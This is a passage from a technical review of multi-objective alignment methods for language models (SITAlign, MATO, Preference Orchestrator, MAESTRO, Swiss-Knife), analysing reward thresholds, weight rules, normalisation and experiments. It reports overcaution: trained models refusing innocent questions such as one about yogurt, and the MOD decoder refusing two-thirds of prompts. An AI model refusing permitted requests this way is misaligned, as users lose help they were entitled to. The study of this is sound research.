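Chehade and colleagues first tested whether an answer can be harmless enough that a higher harmlessness score adds little. They scored answers from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. Above −12, raising the score brought less and less improvement, which supports using a threshold, but GPT-4 still judged about 10% of the answers above −12 harmful.

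In the main tests, the researchers set each threshold so that GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the baseline's on the secondary objective half the time. SITAlign then beat the fixed-weight decoder MOD on the main objective, helpfulness. Its lead in GPT-4's win-or-tie rate was 22.3% with a threshold on harmlessness and about 10% with one on humour. MOD scored higher on the secondary objectives. Giving helpfulness more weight would also have moved MOD's results towards SITAlign's, so the tests show more clearly that SITAlign makes a different trade-off than that it makes a better one.

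One example shows the intended effect of a threshold. When asked which tools are needed to dismember a body, MOD refused. SITAlign also refused, but added that a funeral director or medical examiner could advise on the legal handling of remains.

### Multipliers and anchored weights compared

MATO's weights depend on the gap between the objectives' accumulated rewards, whereas a multiplier depends on how far one objective is from its own threshold. To compare them, suppose the threshold of 0.4 in the two-block example covers the whole text, so reward from earlier blocks counts towards it. The first objective has accumulated a reward of 1, the user prior is 0.8 and 0.2, and τ is 1.

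| Second objective's reward so far | Multiplier | Multiplier as a share of total weight | MATO's weight on the second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The multiplier reaches zero at 0.3, because the remaining 0.1 will come without steering. MATO's weight keeps falling but never reaches zero. It also depends on the other objective's reward. If the first objective's reward rose from 1 to 4 while the second's stayed at 1, MATO's weight on the second would increase from 0.20 to 0.83, while the multiplier would stay at zero. If both rewards were zero, there would be no gap between them, so MATO would keep the user prior of 0.2, whereas the multiplier would be 1.59.

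The multiplier suits a safety standard better than anchored weights do. An answer that is already safe enough does not need to be safer just because it has become funnier, and an unsafe answer needs correcting even if it is also dull. Anchored weights suit qualities that the user always wants more of, because a multiplier of zero does not reward exceeding the minimum.

Multipliers also tend to leave the text exactly at its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports an experiment that selected among complete answers by helpfulness minus a multiplier times harmfulness. Multipliers below the calibrated value let average harm exceed the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated value put average harm right at the limit, where a small error in the harm score is enough to exceed it. A developer can allow for this by setting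 a threshold stricter than the limit the text actually has to meet.

### Who sets the thresholds, and what if they conflict

Most users would not know what a reward threshold of −12 means. Chehade and colleagues reply that finding a suitable threshold is not particularly hard for a given reward model, because GPT-4's judgments or human feedback can show where answers become acceptable. The developer can do this once, and the threshold then corresponds to something people can check, such as 90% of answers being harmless, which a weight of 0.3 does not.

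Still, choosing a threshold often means choosing a trade-off. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies multipliers during training, a looser limit on harm made answers more helpful but less harmless. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well. That is a reasonable way to tune a system, but it trades harmlessness against helpfulness when the limit is chosen and treats harmlessness as fixed only afterwards.

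SITAlign's limits also apply to averages. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, the decoder still picks A 60% of the time, and A scores zero on the second objective. The limit is therefore not a veto, which would have to rule out individual continuations. An unlucky draw may also leave a prefix from which no continuation reaches the threshold.

When thresholds cannot all be met, the exact problem has no solution. In the example, a threshold of 1.1 is unreachable because B is worth only 1, and the correct multiplier grows without limit. SITAlign's formula instead returns 1.2, which gives B a probability of 0.31, and decoding continues without a warning. RMOD avoids this difficulty by maximizing the level of the worst-served objective instead of requiring a particular level. A designer who wants thresholds could rank them and drop the least important first, or have the system decline to answer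 when a vital one cannot be met.

### Predicting the weights from the prompt

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep weights, but the user doesn't have to choose them. They train a small language model, the adapter, to output a set of weights for each prompt.

The training data are existing comparisons in which people preferred one response to another. For each preferred response, the researchers compute the reward r_k for every objective and set the target weights in proportion to exp(r_k/0.1). Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The method assumes that people prefer a response because it balances the objectives well, so its strengths show what matters for that prompt.

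This formula has the opposite sign to MATO's, which gives more weight to objectives with low rewards. It also gives more weight to objectives that are easy to satisfy, whether or not they are important. Almost any answer to a question about gardening is harmless, so harmlessness may get a high weight where nothing is at stake. The data also reflect the annotators' priorities, which may not be the user's. In one version of the method, users can override the prediction by supplying their own weights.

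Liu, Xu and their co-authors offer a theorem that predicted weights are better than fixed ones. It assumes that each prompt x has true optimal weights w*(x) and measures the alignment gap, which is how much using other weights lowers the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. It also assumes that different weights produce sufficiently different rewards, that the objective is strongly curved, and that the objective has a positive lower bound. The gap for fixed weights is then at least a constant times the average of ‖w*(x) − w_fixed‖². For the adapter, the gap is at least a constant times a term that shrinks as log(1/δ)/N, where N is the number of training examples and the result holds with probability 1 − δ.

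Both results are lower bounds, so they do not prove that the adapter's gap is smaller. The proof also assumes that every response has probability at least c > 0, and the bounds are proportional to c². With a million possible responses, c² is at most 10⁻¹², so the bound for fixed weights is practically zero. A sounder argument follows from the derivation of the tilted distribution, where the loss from using a distribution π instead of the optimum π* is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). This loss falls to zero as the predicted weights approach the true ones. But the adapter learns to predict the exponential formula's weights, which have not been shown to be the true ones.

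The experimental results are stronger. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on four rewards, once with equal weights and once with weights from the adapter. The adapter's weights raised the win rate from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, and from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts. Equal weights were a weak baseline on Arena-Hard, where ordinary training on a single reward reached 55.3%. Both benchmarks also measure overall quality rather than balance among the objectives.

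The adapter also helped when it set weights only during training. In another experiment, a model learned to follow weights written in its prompt, and the adapter chose the weights for part of its training. With equal weights at test time, this model scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for a similar method that drew its training weights at random. The choice of training weights therefore seems to matter even for users who set their own.

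### Training one model for all weights

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) build their method, MAESTRO, around that choice in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. A single model reads the user's weights from a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning rewards it according to those weights. The training weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of numbers that sum to 1. Its parameters determine whether it favours balanced or extreme weights.

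No fixed setting worked for every pair of objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness, where extreme weights worked better. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution of weights during training. In each round, the model answers 8 prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution, and an adversary shifts the distribution towards weights with low scores. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution.

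This is a max-min game like RMOD's, but the worst case is a user's set of weights instead of an objective, and the game ends before deployment. Lee and colleagues use a short calculation to show why an average is not enough. Suppose a change to the model raises the score by 1 for 90% of the weights and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training would accept the change, but a max-min rule would reject it if those 10% were already the worst served.

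The adversary can also waste effort on weights where the model cannot improve, because a low score may mean either that the model needs more training at those weights or that the objectives conflict too much for any model to do better. The method's optimality result does not settle this, because it assumes a single model that comes within ε of the best possible score at every set of weights. It proves that this model is within ε of winning the game, but not that training will find it.

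Lee and co-authors tested MAESTRO with Llama-2 7B. The table gives each method's lowest weighted reward across the 11 tested weightings, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups averages the parameters of models trained on mixed rewards, and Panacea builds the objectives' weights into parameters added to a model.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness | GPU-hours, first pair |
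|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 | at least 18.78 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO's lead on the two dialogue pairs is many times the variation between runs. The lead disappears for summaries, where the two reward models ranked answers almost independently, so there was little trade-off to learn. On the first dialogue pair, MAESTRO also stayed ahead when the researchers rescored the answers with reward models not used in training.

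The rescoring exposed a problem with high weights on harmlessness. On one dataset, the models from every training method refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the training reward favoured refusals. This supports using thresholds, because a harmlessness threshold would remove the reward for extra caution once an answer was safe enough.

### The cost of deciding early

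MAESTRO needs a reward model for each objective, but its training time is modest. With two objectives and similar hardware, MATO's extra decoding time would exceed MAESTRO's training time after roughly 1,000 answers of 300 tokens. Some of the training also carries over to other objectives. Lee and colleagues tested a model trained on one pair of objectives by giving it a prefix that described the other pair. Its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

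A model can correct an answer that is going wrong even when the objectives' weights are fixed in advance, because it chooses each token based on the text so far. If the reward for a finished text rises more with the first joke than with the fifth, training encourages the model to add humour where it is missing. If every joke adds the same reward, training provides no such encouragement, and only a threshold or a changing weight would make up the shortfall. It is unknown how well this self-correction works in practice, because Lee and colleagues did not compare MAESTRO with any decoder that changes its weights.

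## Whether rewards for different objectives can be compared

Threshold methods compare each objective's reward with its own limit, whereas RMOD and MATO compare the rewards with each other and shift weight to the objective with the lower one. This makes sense only if the rewards are on the same scale. A humour reward of 0.5 and a helpfulness reward of 2.0 show that the text does worse on humour than on helpfulness only if both rewards have the same zero point and the same units.

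Fixed weights are much less affected by this problem. Adding a constant to one reward has no effect on them, and changing its units has the same effect as changing that objective's weight, which the user can correct once. In MATO, both changes alter the weights throughout the text. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that offsets between objectives can affect the comparison, but they do not work out how. We derive the next two results from their weight rule.

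### A different zero for each objective

Let L_k be the log-ratio reward of a finished response, including the factor β, and R_k its true reward. The two differ by the constant that the log-ratio cannot recover, so L_k = R_k − β · ln Z_k. Putting L_k into the weight rule gives

w_k ∝ u_k · exp(−L_k/τ) = u_k · Z_k^(β/τ) · exp(−R_k/τ)

The true rewards would give these same weights if the user prior were proportional to u_k · Z_k^(β/τ), so the unknown constant Z_k acts like a change to the user prior. If the models are optimally tuned, the same factor appears for an unfinished text, with the value of the prefix in place of the true reward.

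For the earlier sentence "The meeting was", with β = 0.2 and the next word treated as the whole answer, Z is 51.9 for helpfulness and 15.7 for humour. If τ is also 0.2, the exponent β/τ is 1, and a user who asked for equal weights in effect gets a prior of 0.77 for helpfulness and 0.23 for humour. If τ is 1, the effective prior is 0.56 for helpfulness and 0.44 for humour. The distortion favours helpfulness because Z is larger when high rewards are easier to reach, and two of the three words are at least somewhat helpful.

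The user cannot correct for this by stating a different prior, because Z changes with every prompt. The error is bounded, though, because β · ln Z_k lies between the base model's average reward and the highest reward available. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, the constants differ by at most 1, and at τ = 1 the ratio of the two prior weights changes by a factor of at most 2.7. Rewards with a wider range, such as the harmlessness scores from −36 to 0 in SITAlign's tests, allow far larger errors.

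The same unknown constant also arises in the theory of learning from human preferences. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes it by measuring value relative to a fixed calibration policy, so any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels. A decoder could use the base model as the calibration policy and subtract its average reward. The table shows the result when the decoder has chosen "long", with equal prior weights and τ = 0.2.

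| Zero point | Helpfulness | Humour | Weight on humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero of the true reward | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| β · ln Z, as in the log-ratio | −0.29 | −0.55 | 0.79 |
| Base model's average | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

By the first measure, "long" falls far short on humour, but by the last it falls equally short on both objectives, because the base model is rarely funny at this point. The right zero point depends on whether the user wants every answer to be equally funny or only as funny as the subject allows, and the user prior does not contain that information.

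MATO uses prompts instead of tuned models, so there is no true reward with a missing constant. Luo and colleagues define the surrogate reward as the log-ratio itself, which sets its zero point by convention.

### Different units

Now suppose that the first objective's reward doubles for every text, as it would if someone changed its units. Its factor in the weight rule becomes

exp(−2R_1/τ) = exp( −R_1/(τ/2) )

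Doubling the scale of one objective's rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature for that objective alone. In the earlier example, with accumulated rewards of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for the other objective, equal prior weights and τ = 1, doubling the helpfulness scale changes MATO's weights from 0.18 and 0.82 to 0.03 and 0.97.

After the doubling, the weights also no longer depend only on the gap between the original rewards. If both objectives have an original reward of 3, they should have equal weights, but helpfulness gets 0.05. If both have an original reward of −3, it gets 0.95. An objective measured in larger units therefore loses weight when the text scores well on it and gains weight when the text scores badly, even if the other objective has the same original reward.

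With surrogate rewards, the units depend on how strongly each prompt changes the model's predictions. In the invented probabilities used earlier to illustrate MATO, the humour prompt changes them more than the helpfulness prompt does. Each word drawn from the base model therefore lowers the humour reward by 0.41 on average and the helpfulness reward by 0.13 (with β = 1), so the gap between them grows by an average of 0.28 per word. The base model may be neglecting humour, or the humour prompt may simply have a stronger effect, and these numbers aren't enough to tell which. The mismatch in units partly corrects itself, because a prompt with a stronger effect also changes the text more for each unit of weight.

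### How well the surrogates match model judges

Luo and colleagues tested whether their surrogates rank the objectives as a judge would. They ran finished responses through the model, added up the surrogate reward for each objective, and had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the same responses by a fixed rubric.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B, judged by GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-4o | Qwen3-0.6B, judged by Claude | Qwen3-8B, judged by Claude |
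|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Best–worst accuracy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Ranking accuracy measures how often the surrogates put the objectives in the judge's order. Best–worst accuracy measures how often they identify the objectives with the highest and lowest ratings. AUROC is the probability that a higher-rated objective has a higher surrogate reward, and random guessing would score 0.5. The larger model does better on five of the six comparisons, but its best–worst accuracy with Claude as the judge is slightly lower.

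These results are evidence that the unknown constants do not dominate the comparison, because large offsets would have disrupted the order more. They provide less evidence about the units, because a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3 put two objectives in the same order. At τ = 1 and with equal prior weights, the lagging objective gets a weight of 0.52 with the smaller gap and 0.95 with the larger one. The test also used finished responses, whereas MATO sets its weights after every token. Luo and colleagues state that their validation does not establish token-level calibration or agreement with human judgments.

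Two variants of the prompt were also used to test whether its wording matters. One rephrased the instruction and put the name and description of the preference on separate lines. The other put the description first and the instruction last. The rankings of the rewards agreed with the original ones at rates of 0.94 and 0.91. But both variants kept the name and description word for word, so the test does not cover cases where two users describe the same preference in their own words. For example, "amusing" and "hilarious" may well produce surrogates of different sizes.

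### What the judges miss

Agreement with a judge is only as informative as the judge's scores. GPT-4o gave scores from 3 to 5 to MATO's ungrammatical answer about the bench and the kid. The plain prompt produced only that answer's opening words, "The bench kid line ride sit", and scored 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the higher scores came from the description that MATO added. This could happen because the judge was instructed to consider only the given criterion, and none of the criteria for this query (vivid imagery, familiarity with public spaces, a real-world scenario and inclusive language) required a grammatical sentence.

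MATO's answer about a trip to Okinawa has a similar weakness. It scored 4 on all four preferences, including one for unique activities, but it recommended the "Okinawa Bamboo Forest" and "Okinawa's Old Town", which read more like generic labels than places a visitor could look up.

A judge can also give the same response different scores. In *Swiss-Knife*, published in September 2026, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model score responses from two identical configurations in separate passes. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 for harmfulness but only 0.27 for helpfulness. Helpfulness scores for identical responses differed by 0.167 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over hundreds of responses removes much of this noise, but the noise has a larger effect on a test of whether the surrogates order the objectives correctly within single responses.

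### Swiss-Knife's tournament

Swiss-Knife is a decoder with fixed weights that compares candidate continuations in pairs. At each step it does the following:

- A 3-billion-parameter model proposes seven candidates for the next part of the answer.
- For each objective, a version of a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for that objective scores the candidates by log-ratio.
- The program standardises the seven scores for each objective by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then adds them up with the user's weights.
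- The candidates play five rounds of pairwise matches and earn ratings under the Elo system used in chess.
- The program draws the winner at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and high weighted scores.

The standardising step, the subject of Theorem 3, solves the scale problem. The matches cannot, because the objectives have already been combined into a single score by the time they start. If someone multiplies all scores for one objective by a positive number a and adds b, the standardised scores stay the same, because b cancels in the subtraction and a cancels in the division. Without this step, an objective's influence is its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. In the experiments, the typical standard deviation was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, honesty would therefore have had about 9% of the influence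 instead of a third.

Two other theorems concern the matches. Theorem 1 starts from six requirements for a rating rule. Among them are that the order of the candidates must not matter, that a higher score must raise a candidate's rating, and that uncertain scores must count for less. The rating must then have the form

rating of i = Σ g( (μ_i − μ_j) / s(σ_i, σ_j) )

The sum runs over all other candidates j. Here μ is the weighted score, σ is its uncertainty, s combines two uncertainties into one scale, and g is an increasing function with g(−u) = −g(u). One requirement is that the rating be a sum over pairs, so the theorem assumes pairwise comparison and does not justify it. The researchers also note a gap in the proof, which needs the further assumption that the two uncertainties enter only through their combined scale.

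If all candidates are equally uncertain, this formula ranks them in the same order as their scores, because g is increasing. Pairwise comparison can therefore change the order only through differences in uncertainty. The experiments give little reason to trust those differences, since randomly reassigning the uncertainties among the candidates did not make the results measurably worse.

Theorem 2 is the stability result mentioned earlier with RMOD. If every score is wrong by at most δ, the probability of any choice changes by at most 2(N − 1) · G · δ / (T · s_min), where N is the number of candidates, G is the steepest slope of g, T is the temperature of the random draw and s_min is the smallest combined uncertainty. If a program instead always takes the top score, an error just over half that score's lead can reverse its choice completely. A lemma in the same proof implies that when the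 random draw is based directly on the scores, the change in probability is at most δ/T. With seven candidates and Swiss-Knife's choice of g, Theorem 2's limit is lower than this only if s_min exceeds 4.8. The guarantee therefore comes from drawing at random, which RMOD could do without any matches.

### Swiss-Knife's results

The researchers tested seven sets of weights on 120 prompts and had the 32-billion-parameter judge score quality, safety and honesty. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low, was 0.797 for Swiss-Knife and 0.750 for the unsteered model. MOD reached only 0.474 because it refused two-thirds of the prompts. Its score is so far below the unsteered model's that it may reflect the particular tuned models or settings more than the use of fixed weights. Swiss-Knife produced 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model.

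Switching off the standardising step on half of the prompts reduced quality from 0.79 to 0.60 and honesty from 0.66 to 0.41, and left safety almost unchanged. The researchers took this to confirm Theorem 3, because honesty had the smallest spread and fell the most. The results for individual weight settings suggest a different explanation.

| Weights | With standardising | Without standardising | Loss |
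|---|---|---|---|
| All on one objective (average of three settings) | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| On two or three objectives (average of four settings) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

When one objective has all the weight, its scale relative to the others cannot matter, yet most of the loss appears there too. Even with all the weight on honesty, the honesty score without standardising was only 0.40. The likelier cause is that the test removed standardising everywhere, including from the final draw. There, the ratings came to outweigh the objectives' scores by a factor of 524, compared with about 1 before. The researchers concede that the experiment does not separate the two roles of standardising. (The figures with standardising come from all 120 prompts and those without it from 60, so the losses are approximate.)

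The weights were not very effective even when the scores were comparable. With all the weight on honesty, Swiss-Knife scored 0.649 for honesty, less than the 0.694 it reached at two settings that also gave weight to other objectives. Across all objectives and settings, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its score was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few settings.

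A separate test on 125 harmlessness prompts came closer to isolating the effect of the matches. Swiss-Knife's tournament had a toxicity score of 0.047, compared with 0.089 for a simpler version in which the higher-scoring candidate always won its match, regardless of uncertainty. This reduction does not show that pairwise comparison beats direct scoring, because both versions compare candidates in pairs and the simpler one also left the objective's score out of the final draw.

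### What relative scores would lose

A designer could still try using pairwise scores in MATO's weight rule. For each objective, the score could be the share of rival candidates that the chosen text beats. This share runs from 0 to 1 for every objective, whatever the zero point and units of the underlying reward.

However, they would lose the level of the reward. If all seven candidates for an answer about tax law lack humour, choosing the least humourless one would still give humour a perfect score and lower its weight when the text most lacks it. Small and large leads would also count the same, although MATO's rule is meant to respond more strongly to a large gap than to a small one.

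Standardised scores keep the relative size of the gaps but also lose the average level, because the scores in each batch always average zero. In the earlier example, words drawn from the base model reduce humour by 0.41 and helpfulness by 0.13 on average. Subtracting the batch average would make both figures zero. The rule could then correct an imbalance caused by the decoder's choices but not one already present in the base model's writing, even though that second kind is usually the reason for steering the model.

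Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. In Swiss-Knife, it magnifies differences in honesty scores about six times as much as differences in harmlessness scores. That is right if the honesty model scores on a narrower scale, but wrong if the seven candidates are about equally honest and their scores differ mostly by chance.

Losing a reward's level matters less in training. MAESTRO's adversary, which searches for the user weights for which a model performs worst, also rescales each reward within a batch. But in Lee and colleagues' setup, the responses in that batch were written for different weights, and the adversary only has to identify which of those weights did worse than the others, whereas MATO has to compare different objectives within one text.

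### Whether normalising would be enough

Scoring candidates against a fixed reference, rather than against each other, would preserve more of each reward's absolute level. A dull answer would then get a low humour score even if every other candidate were equally dull. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that samples many answers from the starting model and records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. It uses those numbers to normalise the rewards throughout training, so that rewards with a large range do not dominate the others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises rewards during training for this reason.

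Normalizing a reward with a single mean and standard deviation cannot remove an offset that changes with the prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and compared their scores from a helpfulness reward model with their ranks. The scores did not match the ranks for most prompts, and the size of the mismatch varied across prompts. The same score can therefore indicate an unusually good answer to one prompt and an ordinary answer to another.

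MATO could calculate a separate reference for each prompt. The base model would write several drafts, and the decoder would compare the rewards for the text so far with those for the drafts at the same length. This needs no training, only some extra computation before the first token. But it sets the base model's average to zero for every objective, which hides any objective on which the base model does poorly for that prompt. A low average humour score may mean that the reward's baseline is low for this prompt or that the base model's answers aren't funny, and the rewards alone can't distinguish these explanations.

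Comparing rewards for different objectives takes information beyond the scores themselves. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), on combining several judges' scores, warns that converting scores to ranks does not justify adding them. Unless equal differences in a judge's scores already mean the same thing, the scores have to be mapped to a common target, for example by fitting an increasing function to separate calibration data. Those judges have a common target because they all assess the same quality, but someone would have to define one for objectives as different as humour and helpfulness.

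One possible target is the share of readers who find that a text has enough of a given quality. A humour score of 0.6 would then mean that 60% of readers find the text funny enough, which people can check, and a lower score for one objective than another would mean that more readers find it lacking. Collecting these judgments for each objective, on enough prompts to capture the changing offsets, would remove MATO's main practical advantage, which is that a new objective needs only a sentence of description. It would be feasible for a service with a few permanent objectives, but not for someone who types in a new preference for a single answer.

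## What the temperature does to stability and balance

If the rewards were comparable, MATO could use them to identify which objective is behind. The weight temperature τ determines how strongly the weights shift toward that objective. In the earlier example, drawing the word "glacial" changed the gap between the humour and helpfulness rewards by 2.30. At τ = 1, this change multiplies the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the humour weight by 10. At τ = 10 the factor is 1.26, and at τ = 0.1 it is ten billion.

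### The rule as a betting strategy

MATO's weight rule is the Hedge algorithm when it is computed token by token, with each weight multiplied by exp(−reward/τ). Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, using the example of a gambler who loses at the races and lets his friends bet for him. He divides his stake among them. After every race, each friend has a loss between 0 and 1, and the gambler reduces the shares of friends with high losses.

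The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) writes the shrinking factor as exp(−ε · loss), where ε is the learning rate. MATO's rule has the same form, with objectives as the friends and 1/τ as the learning rate. The user prior supplies the starting shares, which Freund and Schapire also call a prior. Rewards take the place of losses because the rule is meant to find the objective with the lowest reward, just as the gambler tries to find the friend with the lowest loss.

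Freund and Schapire's Theorem 2 limits how much worse the gambler does than his best friend. In MATO's terms, if all token rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every objective i

Σ (weighted reward of each token) ≤ ( R_i/τ + ln(1/u_i) ) / ( 1 − exp(−1/τ) )

The left side adds up the rewards under the weights used at each token, R_i is the total reward of objective i, and u_i is its prior weight. With two objectives, equal prior weights and τ = 1, the right side is 1.58 · R_i + 1.10. A lower learning rate gives a tighter bound on long sequences. For 300 tokens, the rate Freund and Schapire recommend corresponds to τ ≈ 15, and the bound becomes R_i + 21. If the lowest total reward for any objective is 100, the weighted total can be at most 121, compared with 159 at τ = 1.

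This would protect the worst-served objective if, for any weights, the decoder could always find a token whose weighted reward was at least v. Over 300 tokens, the weighted total would then be at least 300 · v, so no objective could end up with less than 300 · v − 21. Freund and Schapire apply their bound to repeated games in a similar way.

MATO does not meet the conditions for this guarantee:

- Token rewards have no fixed range. At β = 1, a word that a prompt makes a hundred times as likely has a reward of 4.6, and a word that the prompt makes less likely has a negative one. *Adaptive Decision-Making with Constraints and Dependent Losses* (2023) notes that minor extensions of the algorithm can handle losses with an unknown upper limit, but MATO does not use them.
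- The right learning rate depends on the length of the text, which is unknown until the model stops. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a constant rate achieves the usual worst-case bound only if the number of rounds is known in advance. Otherwise the rate should fall with the square root of the number of rounds so far, which for MATO means that τ should grow.
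- No fixed v exists for a text. The available words change with every token, and the decoder samples from a distribution tied to the base model instead of choosing the word with the highest weighted reward.

The theorem allows the losses to depend on the weights, so it still holds even though MATO influences its own text. But it compares the weights only on the text that the decoder wrote. Other weights would have led to different text, with different rewards.

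Hedge also has a different purpose from MATO. The gambler in Hedge wants to find his most successful friend, so he succeeds if he ends up giving that friend all his money. When MATO's weights converge in the same way, all the weight goes to the objective that the text satisfies least, leaving none for the others the user asked for.

### Swings from token to token

Feedback keeps the weights from becoming extreme. A higher weight on humour makes funny words more likely, which raises the humour reward and brings the weight down again. To see how τ affects this loop, suppose the choice between "long", "unproductive" and "glacial" came up at every token, with the same prompted probabilities as before. At a weight of 0.57 on humour, both rewards would grow equally fast on average, and the weights would not tend to move.

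τ does not change this resting point, but it determines whether the weights settle there. Ignoring the randomness of the draws, the weights near the resting point approach it steadily if τ is above 0.36. Between 0.18 and 0.36, they overshoot at every step but still settle, and below 0.18 they keep swinging from side to side.

The random draws add much larger swings in the weights. At τ = 1, drawing "glacial" lowers the humour weight from 0.57 to 0.12, and drawing "unproductive" raises it to 0.88. At τ = 10, the same two words move it only to 0.51 and 0.61. So even when the weights are stable on average, a small τ makes each word depend heavily on the one before it.

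Luo and colleagues traced the rewards and weights in a few responses. In an explanation of quantum entanglement with equal weights on expertise and accessibility, the two rewards fluctuated but stayed close to each other. In another response, the rewards for informativeness and conciseness rose together. The feedback therefore works for at least some pairs of objectives that seem to conflict. In all of these examples, however, the model could serve both objectives.

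### How length raises the stakes

Feedback fails when an objective does not respond to its weight. An answer about tax law may contain hardly any humour however much weight humour gets, so the gap between the rewards keeps growing. If it grows by 0.02 per token at β = 1, the two prompts differ by only about 2%, on average, in how much they raise the probability of each written token. At τ = 1, this growth multiplies the ratio between the weights by exp(0.02 · 100) = 7.4 after 100 tokens and by exp(10), or about 22,000, after 500.

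| Tokens written | Factor on the odds, τ = 1 | Lagging weight, prior 0.5, τ = 1 | Lagging weight, prior 0.2, τ = 1 | Lagging weight, prior 0.2, τ = 10 | Lagging weight, prior 0.2, τ = 1 and a KL limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 22,026 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

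An objective that the text cannot satisfy ends up with almost all the weight, even if the user gave it only 0.2. If that objective is humour, the extra weight does not make the text funnier, but it reduces the influence of helpfulness, which would have improved with more weight. A higher temperature τ only delays this. At τ = 10, the weights take 500 tokens to reach the values they reach after 50 at τ = 1.

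*Stability Conditions for Online Learnability* (2011) shows that Hedge with a fixed learning rate solves a minimisation problem in which the KL penalty counts only once, at the start. But the rewards add up with every token, so the penalty τ · KL(w ‖ u) is large compared with the accumulated gap in a short text and negligible in a long one.

A hard limit ε on the divergence from the user prior, as in robust training, would hold for text of any length. The weights would still be an exponential tilt of the prior, but the multiplier that replaces τ would grow in proportion to the gap. With a prior of 0.8 and 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the weight on the second objective would stay between 0.05 and 0.40.

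A hard limit on its own makes the weights change more abruptly. Movement within the limit isn't penalized, so any gap between the objectives, however small, sends the weights all the way to the boundary. If two objectives alternate in being slightly ahead, the second weight flips between 0.40 and 0.05. Using the penalty and the limit together avoids this. The weights then follow MATO's rule until they reach the boundary, after 48 tokens in the example, and stay there. The only extra computation is a search for one number, the effective temperature that keeps the divergence at ε. The user or developer would have to choose ε, but it is easier to interpret than τ because it translates directly into a range for each weight.

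### MATO's tests of the temperature

Luo and colleagues varied τ on a subset of the Multifaceted queries with Qwen3-0.6B and got the best results at τ = 1. They explain that a smaller τ makes the weights too extreme, which can destabilise the optimisation, while a larger one leaves the weights too flat to help a neglected objective. RMOD's sweep of 1/β showed a similar pattern at the extremes.

This τ may not be the best choice for other uses. In a related test with the same model, MATO's answers averaged 134 tokens. If the gap per token is the same in longer answers, a 500-token answer would need τ ≈ 3.7 to end with the same weights. The sweep also used queries from the same dataset as MATO's main test, so choosing τ this way may have slightly improved the main results.

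The researchers recognise that accumulated rewards can grow with the length of a response and preserve early imbalances. They therefore compared the sum with two alternatives on 100 fixed queries, again with Qwen3-0.6B and with GPT-4o as the judge. The running mean divides each total by the number of tokens so far. The moving average m gives more influence to recent tokens and follows the rule

m ← 0.95 · m + 0.05 · r

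where r is the reward of the latest token.

| Accumulation | Average score | Worst score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.76 | 1.87 | 134 |
| Running mean | 2.85 | 1.83 | 125 |
| Moving average | 2.88 | 1.90 | 124 |

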